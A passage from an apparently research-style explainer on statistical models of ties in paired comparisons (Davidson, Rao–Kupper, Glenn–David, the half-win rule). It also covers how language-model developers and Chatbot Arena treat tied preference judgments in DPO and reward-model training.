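In the example, the model sets the odds that A wins outright, 48/52, equal to *a*/(*tb*), and the odds that A wins or ties, 68/32, equal to *ta*/*b*. Multiplying the two gives (*a*/*b*)² = 1.96, so *a*/*b* is 1.40. Dividing the second by the first gives *t*² = 2.30, so *t* is about 1.52. In a forced choice, A would win with probability 1.40/2.40, or 58.3%, the same as in the Glenn–David model.

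### Davidson's geometric mean

In 1970 the statistician R. R. Davidson started from Luce's axiom instead of a threshold. According to Chen and colleagues, he required the odds of A winning rather than B to be *a*/*b*, and the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities (the square root of their product).

These requirements determine the model. If A wins with probability *ka* and B with probability *kb*, a tie has probability *nk*√(*ab*), where *n* sets how common ties are. The three must sum to 1, so *k* is 1/(*a* + *b* + *n*√(*ab*)) and

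P(A wins) = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*√(*ab*))

P(tie) = *n*√(*ab*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*√(*ab*)).

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) explain in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that ties are most likely between options of equal strength, which tie at a rate of *n*/(2 + *n*). The tie rate depends only on the ratio of the strengths, so two equally excellent options tie as often as two equally terrible ones. The paper also extends the model to choices among more than two options, where several can share first place.

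In the example, *a*/*b* is 48/32, or 1.5, and *n* is 20/√(48 × 32), or about 0.51. A's share in a forced choice is 60%.

### When dropping ties is harmless

In Davidson's model, the probabilities of A winning and of B winning have the same denominator. Dividing one by the other cancels it, so the odds among decisive answers are

*a* / *b*,

exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. An analyst who drops the ties therefore still estimates the right odds, and the size of *n* doesn't matter.

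This proof does not depend on the square root, because any other weight for ties would also cancel, as the strength of "don't know" did under Luce's axiom.

In the Rao–Kupper model the denominators differ. The odds among decisive answers are

*a*(*b* + *ta*) / [*b*(*a* + *tb*)],

which is *a*/*b* multiplied by (*b* + *ta*)/(*a* + *tb*). The top of this extra factor exceeds the bottom by (*t* − 1)(*a* − *b*). If A is stronger and ties occur, the factor is greater than 1, so dropping the ties overstates A's lead. It never changes which option leads.

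For options close in strength, dropping ties inflates the log-odds by a proportion equal to the tie rate between equally strong options. When *t* is 1.52, this inflation is 21%. In the example, dropping ties gives log-odds of 0.405 instead of 0.337. As the gap in strength grows, the absolute error in the log-odds rises towards ln *t*, or 0.42.

Dropping ties fails here because people who felt little difference lean towards A less than everyone else. If the 20 undecided people were forced to choose, they would split about 10.3 to 9.7 under the Rao–Kupper model and 12 to 8 under Davidson's model.

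### Why one pair cannot settle the matter

All three models reproduce the 48%, 32% and 20% shares exactly. Each model has two adjustable numbers, one for the gap and one for the ties, and only two of the three shares are independent because they sum to 100%. A good fit to one pair therefore gives no reason to believe one forced-choice share over another.

The choice of model matters more when ties are common. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, compares two imaginary chess records of 72 games each. In one, A wins 48 games and B wins 24. In the other, A wins 32, B wins 8 and they draw 32. Counting draws as half-wins gives a score of 48 to 24 in both records. The table shows the share of games A would win if draws were impossible, and includes the running example for comparison.

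| Wins for A, wins for B, ties | 48, 24, 0 | 48, 32, 20 | 32, 8, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 66.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Rao–Kupper | 66.7% | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| Glenn–David | 66.7% | 58.3% | 70.6% |
| Half-win rule | 66.7% | 58.0% | 66.7% |

David, Glenn's co-author, objected to Davidson's model because a pair's draws do not affect the estimated gap in strength between the two players. Edwards agrees that this is undesirable, since players who usually draw are presumably close in strength, and argues that draws are not "irrelevant alternatives". Edwards would estimate the strengths first and the tendency to draw afterwards, which again gives something like the half-win rule.

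But the objection is much weaker when many pairs share the same *n*. As Firth and colleagues point out, the fitted strengths in Davidson's model depend on each option's wins plus half its ties, together with the total number of ties. If other games had already fixed *n* at 0.51, both of Edwards's records would give the same estimate, with A about 2.4 times as strong as B. The draws then count as evidence that the players are close. They stop being evidence of this only when *n* has to be estimated from the same pair, because all the information in them then goes into estimating *n*.

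### Predictions for new pairs

Data on several pairs can show which model is wrong, because they provide more independent shares than each model has adjustable numbers. If people compare three options in every pairing, they produce six independent shares, while each of the three models has only three adjustable numbers: two gaps and one number for ties.

Weng tested the Glenn–David model in this way on 12 experiments about colour differences and four about food. The model was acceptable in six of the colour experiments and three of the food experiments, by a standard that a correct model would fail about one time in ten. Replacing the normal noise with another distribution did not make the model acceptable in the rest. The model was therefore often too simple, but the test doesn't show whether the problem was using a single threshold for all pairs or a single score for each option.

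A sharper way to compare the models is to use the numbers fitted to the 48, 32 and 20 to predict the undecided answers for pairs nobody has compared yet. The strength of "don't know" stays at 1.25 in Luce's version, *n* stays at 0.51 in Davidson's, and *t* stays at 1.52 in Rao and Kupper's. The Rao–Kupper strengths are on a slightly different scale, so the Rao–Kupper row uses pairs with the same odds among decisive answers as the other rows.

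| Strengths of the two options | 3 and 3 | 3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce, constant "don't know" | 17% | 27% | 68% |
| Davidson | 20% | 13% | 20% |
| Rao–Kupper | 21% | 9% | 21% |

When one of two strong options becomes ten times weaker, Luce's model predicts more undecided answers and Davidson's predicts fewer. In Luce's model, "don't know" behaves like an outside option, such as leaving the shop, while in Davidson's a tie behaves like indifference, which disappears when one option is clearly better. The models differ most on the pair of weak options, where Luce's predicts that two-thirds of people decline to choose and Davidson's predicts that a fifth do.

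When a survey question has separate answers for "equal" and "neither", the analyst can combine both ideas by giving "equal" a weight of *n*√(*ab*) and "neither" a constant weight *d*. Each answer's probability is then its weight divided by the total, *a* + *b* + *n*√(*ab*) + *d*. The odds of A over B among decisive answers are still *a*/*b*.

Davidson's model is harder to tell from Rao and Kupper's than from Luce's. If the strengths are known, about 50 answers on the pair with strengths of 3 and 0.3 give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between Luce's prediction and Davidson's. Separating Davidson's 13% from Rao and Kupper's 9% needs more than 500. This helps explain why Bradley (1982) reports in *Paired Comparisons* that the two models "give very similar results in applications" and treats the choice between them as a matter of intuitive appeal.

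Very lopsided pairs would be more informative. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the number of ties for each win by the weaker option cannot exceed *t*² − 1, which is 1.3 here. Under Davidson's model, it equals *n*√(*a*/*b*), which keeps growing as the pair becomes more lopsided. For a pair with decisive odds of 100 to 1, Davidson's model predicts about five ties for every upset. But upsets are so rare in such pairs that an analyst would need thousands of answers to count enough of them.

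Only data from forced choices or push questions can test a model's predictions about forced choices, even if the model predicts every tie rate correctly.

### What ties reveal about small gaps

Rao and Kupper, as quoted by Chen and colleagues, complained that a model without ties wastes "the information contained in the no-preference class". Ties do contain information, but less about small gaps than one might expect.

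A tie can't show which option is better, because all three models give the same tie rate when A and B swap strengths. The tie rate is also a poor measure of small gaps. In Davidson's model with *n* at 0.51, equal options tie 20.3% of the time and options at 60–40 tie 20.0% of the time. Detecting that difference would take more than 100,000 answers. The tie rate falls noticeably only for larger gaps, so a high rate can rule out a large gap but can't distinguish a small one from none.

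If *n* is already known from other pairs, keeping the ties does not make the estimated gap more precise when the options are equal. When the odds among decisive answers are 10 to 1, keeping the ties adds as much precision as collecting 26% more decisive answers would, because the scarcity of ties is then also evidence of a large gap. This fits an older result that Bradley cites, J. Hemelrijk's 1952 proof that dropping ties gives the most powerful version of the sign test, which tests only whether people prefer either option. But Bradley adds that estimating a product's share of a market "surely must require other considerations".

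In threshold models, a "tie" button filters out close calls. Without it, someone choosing between options that feel almost the same answers nearly at random, and the analyst can't tell that answer from a confident one. Under the Rao–Kupper model with *t* at 1.52, 100 comparisons of nearly equal options with ties allowed measure the gap as precisely as about 115 forced choices. Under Davidson's model, they measure it only as precisely as about 80, because the ties are no closer calls than the other answers and the analyst doesn't learn which option the person leaned toward. A researcher who expects people to decline to choose because they notice no difference therefore has a statistical reason to offer the button.

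### When the half-win rule distorts

The half-win rule implicitly assumes a model of ties, even though it seems to avoid one. In *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) identified that model by asking what assumption about draws would justify Elo's practice of scoring them as half a win.

Their answer amounts to treating each game as two independent rounds. A player who wins both rounds wins the game, and one round each is a draw. If A wins each round with probability *p*, then A wins the game with probability *p*², loses with probability (1 − *p*)², and draws with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The log-likelihood then contains 2 ln *p* for each win, 2 ln(1 − *p*) for each loss, and ln *p* + ln(1 − *p*) for each draw. A draw therefore counts as half a win plus half a loss, which is the half-win rule.

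This is Davidson's model with *n* equal to 2. If the players' strengths in a single round are *u* and *v*, the three probabilities are in the ratio *u*² to *v*² to 2*uv*. Setting *a* = *u*² and *b* = *v*² makes the last term 2√(*ab*). So the half-win rule assumes that equal options tie half the time. Szczecinski and Djebbi propose a variant called κ-Elo, with an extra number that adjusts the ratings to how often draws occur.

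When *n* is 2, the half-win rule gives log-odds that are exactly half of ln *a* − ln *b* for every pair. This changes the scale of the scores but not their order or relative spacing. For other values of *n*, the shrinkage depends on the gap. When *n* is 0.51, the rule keeps 80% of the log-odds for nearly equal options, 78% at odds of 10 to 1 and 68% at 1,000 to 1. It therefore shrinks large gaps more than small ones, though the shrinkage is nearly uniform for moderate gaps.

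Rankings are affected less than scores. Firth and colleagues note that if every option is compared with every other equally often, Davidson's model ranks the options in order of their wins plus half their ties, whatever *n* is. This order is not guaranteed if some pairs are compared more often than others.

Under a threshold model, the half-win rule also understates gaps, but by less than dropping ties overstates them. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that under the Rao–Kupper model the half-win rule shrinks the log-odds by at most ln[(1 + *t*²)/(2*t*)]. When *t* is 1.52, this limit is 0.08, while dropping ties can cause an error of up to 0.42. If equal options tie half the time, *t* is 3 and the limits are 0.51 for the half-win rule and 1.10 for dropping ties.

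Liu and his co-authors apply this result to forced choices. They assume that people who would have said "equal" toss a coin when they have to choose, which splits the ties evenly. A Bradley–Terry model trained on such answers underestimates the gaps. This conclusion depends on the coin-toss assumption. If people instead followed a slight preference, their choices would produce the Bradley–Terry odds and need no correction.

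### Tie rates that vary by judge, pair or question

A model with a single number for ties assumes that every judge is equally willing to call a tie and that all pairs with the same gap in strength tie equally often. The second assumption fails in chess. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, observes that a draw may be more likely between two strong players than between two weak ones, and builds a model in which the tie rate can rise with the players' strength. He applies it to results from the US Chess Open between 2006 and 2019. Strong players draw more because they make fewer losing mistakes, an explanation specific to chess. In the kidney study, some participants declined to choose more often when both patients were good candidates, and others when both were poor ones, so an analyst should use the data to estimate whether ties rise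 or fall with strength.

Ties can also depend on how similar two options are. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same chatbot, against 35% for unrelated chatbots. Closeness in strength explains only part of this gap, because it remained in most groups of pairs with similar score differences. Yet when voters picked a winner between versions of the same chatbot, they favoured the better one more consistently than the scores implied.

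A threshold model with correlated noise can produce both more ties and more lopsided wins, though the two seem contradictory. Suppose that A's score is 0.2 higher than B's and people need to feel a difference of 0.3 to name a winner. If the noise on the difference has a standard deviation of 1, 23% of people call a tie and A wins 60% of the decisive answers. If A and B share features that correlate their noise and cut the standard deviation to 0.5, ties rise to 42% and A's share of the decisive answers rises to 73%. Bakshi and colleagues leave this explanation for later work and use Davidson's model with a separate tie weight for each kind of pair, so that ties and lopsidedness can vary independently.

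Judges also differ in how readily they call a tie. Under the Rao–Kupper model, dropping ties exaggerates the lead more for judges with a high threshold, even if all the judges share the same *a* and *b*. If each judge has given many answers, the analyst can estimate a separate *t* or *n* for each judge. The analyst can do the same for each question, since people presumably find it easier to separate two texts on grammar than on overall quality.

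Each added tie parameter uses up some of the information in the ties. If every pair has its own tie parameter *n*, Davidson's model gives the same strengths as dropping the ties. The problem is severe for chatbot rankings, because 129 chatbots form 8,256 pairs. For such rankings, Ameli and colleagues (2025) generalised the models of ties so that the tendency to tie can vary between pairs but is built from a few numbers for each chatbot. They also let the noise on different chatbots be correlated, as in Thurstone's model. According to Bakshi and colleagues, when tested on votes held back from the fitting, the version with correlated noise predicted better by some measures but not by others.

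## How do AI developers treat ties in training data, and does keeping them help?

Most developers of language models don't use any of these tie models. They avoid ties when they collect comparisons, or drop them before training. In experiments that kept ties, the language models' answers improved a little or not at all. Keeping ties helped more clearly with pairs of about equally good answers, where a model trained only on decisive comparisons often strongly prefers one of the two.

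### What each treatment does to the loss

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, which here is the negative of the log-likelihood. Write *g* for A's score minus B's, and σ(*g*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)) for the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins. The loss that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 covers both decisive answers and ties:

loss = −*w* ln σ(*g*) − (1 − *w*) ln σ(−*g*).

The weight *w* is 1 if the person prefers A, 0 if the person prefers B and 1/2 for a tie. When *w* is 1, a wider gap *g* between the two scores always lowers the loss, so training keeps widening the gap until other comparisons or a penalty stop it. When *w* is 1/2, the loss is lowest at *g* = 0, so training on a tie pulls the two scores together.

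The table shows how hard a single tie pushes on the gap. Positive numbers raise A relative to B.

| Treatment of the tie | Scores equal | A ahead by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0 | 0 |
| Half-half label | 0 | −0.38 |
| Forced label for A | +0.50 | +0.12 |
| Forced label for B | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Rao–Kupper tie, *t* = 3 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Davidson tie, *n* = 2 | 0 | −0.23 |

When developers drop a tied pair, the gap between the network's scores for the two answers depends only on what it has learned from other pairs. If it scores a long answer far above an equally good short one, the dropped tie can't correct that.

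If people toss a coin when they see no difference, forced labels have the same average effect as half-half labels. For example, if a model predicts an 88% chance that the first answer is preferred, the two possible forced labels give errors of +0.12 and −0.88. These average −0.38, which is also the error from a half-half label. But large datasets usually contain only one label per pair, and a large network can memorize that label even if it came from a coin toss. If people instead follow a slight preference, the forced label contains information that a half-half label lacks.

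All of these losses depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so none of them can record that both answers are bad. A reward model could do this with a "neither" option of constant strength, but DPO could not, because its scores include an unknown term for each prompt that cancels only when one score is subtracted from the other. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *TODO* that a tie model works with DPO only if it depends on this difference alone. The Rao–Kupper, Davidson and Glenn–David models all meet this condition.

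### From half-half labels to discarded pairs

In some of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a program that knew the true reward replaced the human judges. It marked two clips equal when both had earned no points, which was fairly common in some Atari games. The researchers considered these ties informative "as long as they are not too common". They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This limits the predicted probability of any win to 95%, so a single surprising answer can't distort the scores much.

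Close pairs became a problem when researchers began comparing texts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that these comparisons have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the texts are similar. When its authors compared four texts at a time, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, versus 25% by chance.

OpenAI kept ties when it trained WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). It let people rate one answer as better than, worse than or as good as another, and gave ties a 50/50 label when it trained the reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. It also counted ties as half-wins in its evaluation, so its finding that people preferred the model's answers to human-written ones 56% of the time includes ties.

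For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The loss function in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) has a preferred answer in every pair, so it doesn't cover pairs that someone ranked equal.

Meta's annotators for Llama 2, released in 2023, had to pick a winner and grade how much better it was, with "negligibly better / unsure" as the weakest grade. Meta used these grades to set what Liu and colleagues call an adaptive margin, *m*, which is larger for stronger preferences. The loss for a pair becomes −ln σ(*g* − *m*), so training widens the gap *g* more for clear wins. Near-ties stayed in the data, labelled with the winner that annotators had to pick.

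A year later, Meta discarded pairs of similar answers. According to the Llama 3 report, quoted by Chen and colleagues, Meta trained with DPO only on pairs where the chosen answer was "better" or "significantly better" than the other. The developers of Qwen2, a Chinese model from the same year, avoided most close pairs by having their model write several answers to each prompt and pairing the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

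### What developers document now

In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert reports that "almost everyone" trains on comparisons reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer. He calls collecting and processing such data the most opaque part of the training process. Very few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. He considers Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets the best exception. So for most leading models, outsiders can't tell how many ties the developer collected or what happened to them.

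Open datasets contain many ties, some of them hidden. Guo and colleagues counted ties in three:

| Dataset | Who judged | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, by scoring each answer | 17.0% |
| UltraFeedback, reduced to winners and losers | GPT-4 | 12.1% |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | Website visitors | 29.4% |

The second dataset has a winner and a loser in every pair, even though both answers have the same score in 12.1% of pairs. In one example, two answers describe the career of the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois in nearly the same words, and GPT-4 gave both 8.5. A developer who trains on this dataset may not know that the labels for the tied pairs are arbitrary.

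The share of ties also depends on the judge and the question. Liu and colleagues asked two language models whether the answers in each pair of an Anthropic dataset were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 (about 0.5%) as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553 (about 2%).

Research on simulated robots still uses half-half labels. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) trains on simulated human answers that follow the design of a 2021 benchmark. The simulated judge gives a half-half label when two clips are nearly indistinguishable, and the researchers discard the pair when neither clip is informative. Christiano and colleagues used a similar method nine years earlier.

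### DPO with ties

To test whether ties are worth keeping, Chen and colleagues built DPO-RK, a version of DPO based on the Rao–Kupper model, and DPO-D, a version based on Davidson's. In both, a decisive pair adds −ln P(win) to the loss and a tied pair adds −ln P(tie). They set *t* to 3 in DPO-RK and *n* to 2 in DPO-D, so that equally good answers tie half the time.

The researchers knew of no substantial dataset in which people had marked ties, so they built their own. For translation, a language model with 7 billion parameters wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers used existing human comparisons and a model already trained on them. For each post, they treated the pair that this model scored most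 closely as a tie, which made about 15% of the pairs ties.

The table gives each method's best result on Chinese–English translation and on summaries. The drift is the KL divergence, which measures how far tuning has moved the model's output probabilities from the starting model's. The table leaves out one run in which the model wrote translations three times the normal length.

| Method | Translation score | Drift | Summary win rate | Drift |
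|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties dropped | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, ties given a winner | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| DPO-RK, ties kept | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| DPO-D, ties kept | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

Adding ties to plain DPO, which has to treat one answer as the winner, lowered the best score on both tasks. On translation, the two tie-aware versions matched the score that plain DPO reached without ties, with less than half the drift. Less drift is useful because the runs that drifted furthest tended to produce long, repetitive translations that the metric scored too highly.

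Ties reduce drift because DPO scores an answer by how much tuning has changed its log-probability. A tie trains the two answers to have equal scores, which keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the starting model.

The differences in quality are small. On French–English translation, the four methods' best scores were within 0.2 points of one another. The summary win rates come from comparisons with 256 human-written summaries, so each has a standard error of about three points. The gap between 71.5% and 68.0% could therefore be due to chance.

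### A half-half label under another name

DPO-D, as Chen and colleagues set it up, is almost the same as the method OpenAI used for WebGPT. When *n* is 2, Davidson's model is equivalent to the half-win rule with the scores on a different scale. Up to a constant, DPO-D's loss is therefore twice that of plain DPO with half-half labels for ties and half the penalty for drifting. The factor of two should matter little because the researchers' optimizer rescales its steps.

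Although Chen and colleagues didn't test half-half labels under that name, their results can be read as a comparison of dropping, forcing and splitting ties. For Chinese–English translation, they report four penalties at which all three treatments can be compared and no run produced extremely long text. These are the averages:

| Treatment of ties, same penalty | Translation score | Drift |
|---|---|---|
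| Dropped | 66.4 | 59 |
| Given a winner | 66.6 | 24 |
| Half-half label | 67.0 | 17 |

Half-half labels did best on both measures. But a developer who drops ties can get most of the benefit by raising the penalty, which is how plain DPO reached 67.1 in the earlier table. Ties made the model less sensitive to the choice of penalty but did not improve its best translations.

### The same loss with real votes

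TODO, the method of Guo and colleagues, has the same loss as DPO-RK but a lower threshold, ln *t* = 0.5 instead of 1.1. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. Since the size of the set was fixed, each tie replaced a decisive pair. This is a harder test than adding ties to existing data, because a tie has to be as useful as the decisive pair it replaces.

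On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions where GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten, Mistral scored 6.74 with TODO and 6.46 with DPO when the training data had no ties. With 30% ties, the scores fell to 6.24 and 6.14. TODO's advantage on Mistral therefore can't come from ties. It may come from the threshold, which acts like a fixed margin, so a comparison with a clear winner keeps affecting training until the gap between the two responses is wider. Some ties did help Llama 3, whose score with TODO rose from 6.74 without ties to 6.91 with 20% ties.

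Other results suggest that differences of this size may be noise. On six multiple-choice tests, Mistral trained with plain DPO averaged 66.2% with no ties, 70.6% with 10% ties, 70.8% with 20% and 65.6% with 30%. There is no obvious reason why 10% or 20% ties would raise the average by more than four points and 30% would erase the gain.

Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena, so this is the most direct test here of ties that people chose themselves. The table shows how often the trained model picked the winner in 1,500 other comparisons.

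| Method | No ties | 17% ties |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| TODO, ln *t* = 0.1 | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| TODO, ln *t* = 0.2 | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| TODO, ln *t* = 0.5 | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| TODO, ln *t* = 0.8 | 77.3% | 76.4% |

Ties helped by 1.7 points at the lowest threshold and hurt by 0.9 points at the highest. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the gain at the lowest threshold is suggestive at best. Both research teams found that ties assigned an arbitrary winner tend to make plain DPO worse.

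### Ties labelled by language models

Liu and colleagues also trained a model with the Rao–Kupper method, using the ties that Llama 3 and Qwen2 had labelled in Anthropic's data. They compared it with a model trained by plain DPO on the same pairs, using one language model to label the ties and the other to judge the answers. The tie-aware model won more often as the share of ties in the training data rose, and it won clearly when the data consisted only of ties. But in that case plain DPO was learning from nearly arbitrary labels. The result is good evidence against forcing a choice between tied answers, but it doesn't show that keeping ties is better than dropping them.

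They also tried to correct ordinary forced-choice data. They had proved that if people toss a coin when two answers seem equal, a Bradley–Terry model learns gaps that are too small. Their correction calculates the larger gap that would have produced the learned one and uses it in the loss. This raised a very small model's accuracy on unseen comparisons from 53% to 60%. A larger model trained with the correction beat plain DPO in 56% of comparisons according to one judge and 54% according to the other, excluding those the judges called ties.

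However, the correction appears to work in the wrong direction. Training stops when the score gap used in the loss matches the odds in the data. If the loss enlarges that gap, training stops at a smaller actual gap than before, so the correction should shrink the gap further instead of restoring it. The improvement in accuracy may be real, but it probably has another cause.

### Learning how strong a preference is

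A tie is the weakest possible preference, so a developer could also ask how strong every preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn from rough signs of strength, such as how quickly a person answered. Because some people are always fast, the method can limit its comparisons to answers from the same person.

The method sorts a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to put its score gaps in the same order. It applies Luce's ratio rule to the comparisons themselves, giving each one a strength of e^*g*, where *g* is the winner's score minus the loser's. The rule gives the probability that each comparison comes first, and then applies again to those that remain. An artificial entry with a gap of zero always comes last, which pushes every winner's score above the loser's. If a group contains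 only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. They evaluated the reward models on RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether such models recognize the better answer.

- Agreement among the four people raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary model. It also matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.
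- People's own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.
- Response time was not useful. The annotators also had to write justifications and fill in other ratings, which may have hidden any link between speed and strength.

The best signal was also the most expensive, because several people must judge each pair. A two-two split among four people is a kind of tie, even if each person named a winner. Looking for such splits may be a better way to find close pairs than asking one person how sure they are. ResponseRank discards ties, although Kaufmann and colleagues note that it could use them as signs of a small difference.

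### Is dropping ties good enough?

Dropping ties is a fairly good choice if the developer cares only about the quality of the final model. It needs no threshold or tie parameter, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments the best results from dropping ties were about as good as those from the tie-aware methods. A developer who can easily generate more answers can also replace a close pair with a clearer one, as Qwen2's developers did.

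Human judgments are expensive, however. Lambert describes a typical contract for human data as costing about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out. If a fifth of the remaining judgments are ties, dropping them wastes the money spent on them. The experiments suggest that ties add little to the model's ability to pick winners, so how much the loss matters depends on what else the model could have learned from them.

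Keeping ties in the training data helps a model avoid strong preferences between nearly equal answers. Chen and colleagues measured the gaps between their models' scores for new pairs of nearly equal translations. At the weakest penalty, the gaps had a standard deviation of 13.2 when training dropped ties, and 1.3 with DPO-RK, which keeps them. A gap of 13 means odds of more than 400,000 to 1 in favour of one of two translations that the metric scored almost the same. With a penalty ten times as strong, the standard deviations were 7.9 and 1.7, so the penalty alone did not solve the problem. The researchers also used the Rao–Kupper model to sort new pairs into clear preferences and ties. At the weakest penalty, they correctly identified 33% of the tied pairs with DPO trained without ties, and 72% with DPO-RK.

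For these figures, the same automatic metric defined the ties in the training data and in the test. People may label ties less consistently, so the benefit with human ties could be smaller. Still, a developer who relies on the size of score gaps, and not only on which answer scores higher, has good reason to keep some ties.

Half-half labels are the easiest way to keep ties, since the standard loss already accepts a weight of 1/2 and needs no new parameter. But they suit only ties that mean "equally good". If annotators also use the same button for "can't tell" and "both bad", the half-half label pulls together the scores of responses that nobody has judged to be equal. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by giving people separate buttons for "equal" and "can't compare". Most datasets reduced to a winner and a loser no longer contain either answer.

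## What do votes on chatbots show about dropping ties?

Voters on Chatbot Arena pick no winner in more than a third of votes, so its records provide a large test of the two simple rules, which are to drop those votes or to count each as half a win for both chatbots. Dropping them predicts later votes slightly better, and both rules rank the chatbots in nearly the same order. The rules disagree more about how far apart two chatbots are, and Arena's votes can't show which rule is more accurate on this, because its voters are not forced to choose.

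### Four buttons

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a visitor types any request, reads the answers of two unnamed chatbots side by side, and votes that A is better, that B is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site offers the last two options to "those who are unsure". Visitors who can't choose after the first answers can also continue the conversation until they prefer one chatbot. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote, and its ranking excludes votes that people cast knowing the names.

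"Both are bad" corresponds fairly well to rejection, but "tie" has to cover several other reasons for declining to choose. A visitor who asks for a Korean translation but can't read Korean has no "don't know" button, and may press "tie" or leave without voting.

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, announced in 2023 that it was replacing Elo ratings with the Bradley–Terry model and would count a tie as "half a win and half a loss" (*Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update*). *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts ties the same way but leaves out "both bad" votes.

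Whether undecided votes are dropped or counted as half-wins affects the size of the gaps between chatbots. In the votes from May 2023 to August 2024, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both bad". Suppose one chatbot wins two-thirds of the decisive votes against another, and 36% of all their votes are undecided. On the Elo scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, the chatbots are 120 points apart if the undecided votes are dropped and 75 points apart if they count as half-wins.

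### Does a draw mean that two chatbots are equal?

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether counting draws improves ratings. They used three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text chatbots, 24,000 on chatbots that search the web and 30,000 on chatbots that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. The "tie" and "both bad" buttons together receive about the same share of votes, so these draws probably include both.

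The researchers went through each set in order of time, predicting every vote from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. In the Elo system, the update to a chatbot's rating is

*K*(*y* − *E*),

where *E* is the score that the ratings predict, *y* is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a draw, and *K* sets the size of the steps. If A is 100 points ahead of B, *E* is 0.64 for A. With *K* at 32, a draw then costs A about 4.5 points and gives them to B. Tang and colleagues compared this practice with skipping the update whenever a vote was a draw. In both versions they still had to predict the draws, which they did by predicting a draw whenever the two chatbots' chances of winning were close enough.

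The table shows the share of votes on web-searching chatbots that each rating system predicted correctly, and the average relative gain from skipping draws across all three sets.

| Rating system | Draws used | Draws skipped | Average gain, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.9% | 45.0% | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated vote by vote | 46.3% | 47.3% | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 47.0% | 47.9% | 0.7% |
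| TrueSkill | 46.9% | 46.9% | 0.5% |

The gains were small but fairly consistent, and 18 of 23 comparisons were statistically significant. Skipping the same number of votes at random changed almost nothing, so the gains don't come from making fewer updates. The researchers also chose the cut-off for predicting a draw to suit the ratings that used draws, which should have favoured those ratings.

These results are evidence against the half-win rule, at least for ratings that change after every vote. They are weaker evidence about whether dropping draws gives the right gaps between ratings. A prediction counts as correct if the favoured outcome happens, however large the predicted gap, so a method that exaggerated every lead could still score well. Tang and colleagues also didn't compare dropping draws with fitting a model of ties, such as Davidson's.

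To see when draws happen, they had GPT-4.1 grade the requests in 3,000 of the votes for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely as usual for the easiest requests and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. If the usual rate is 35%, about 48% of votes on the easiest requests are draws. This makes sense, since a voter has little reason to prefer one chatbot when both name the capital of France. Draws were less common than usual for the most subjective requests and about as common as usual for requests with other grades.

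By contrast, the gap between two chatbots' ratings hardly predicted draws. Draws were noticeably rarer only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws mostly reflect the request rather than equal ability.

Davidson's model predicts a similarly weak link between ties and ratings, even though it makes ties most likely between equals. If equally strong chatbots tie 35% of the time, the model predicts ties 34% of the time at odds of 2 to 1 and 32% at odds of 3 to 1, or 0.96 and 0.91 times the rate for equals. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of 191 Elo points, which is large for two chatbots on the site. So the weak link found in the votes doesn't refute the model, but it does confirm that a single draw is poor evidence that two chatbots are close.

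### Voters who became harder to please

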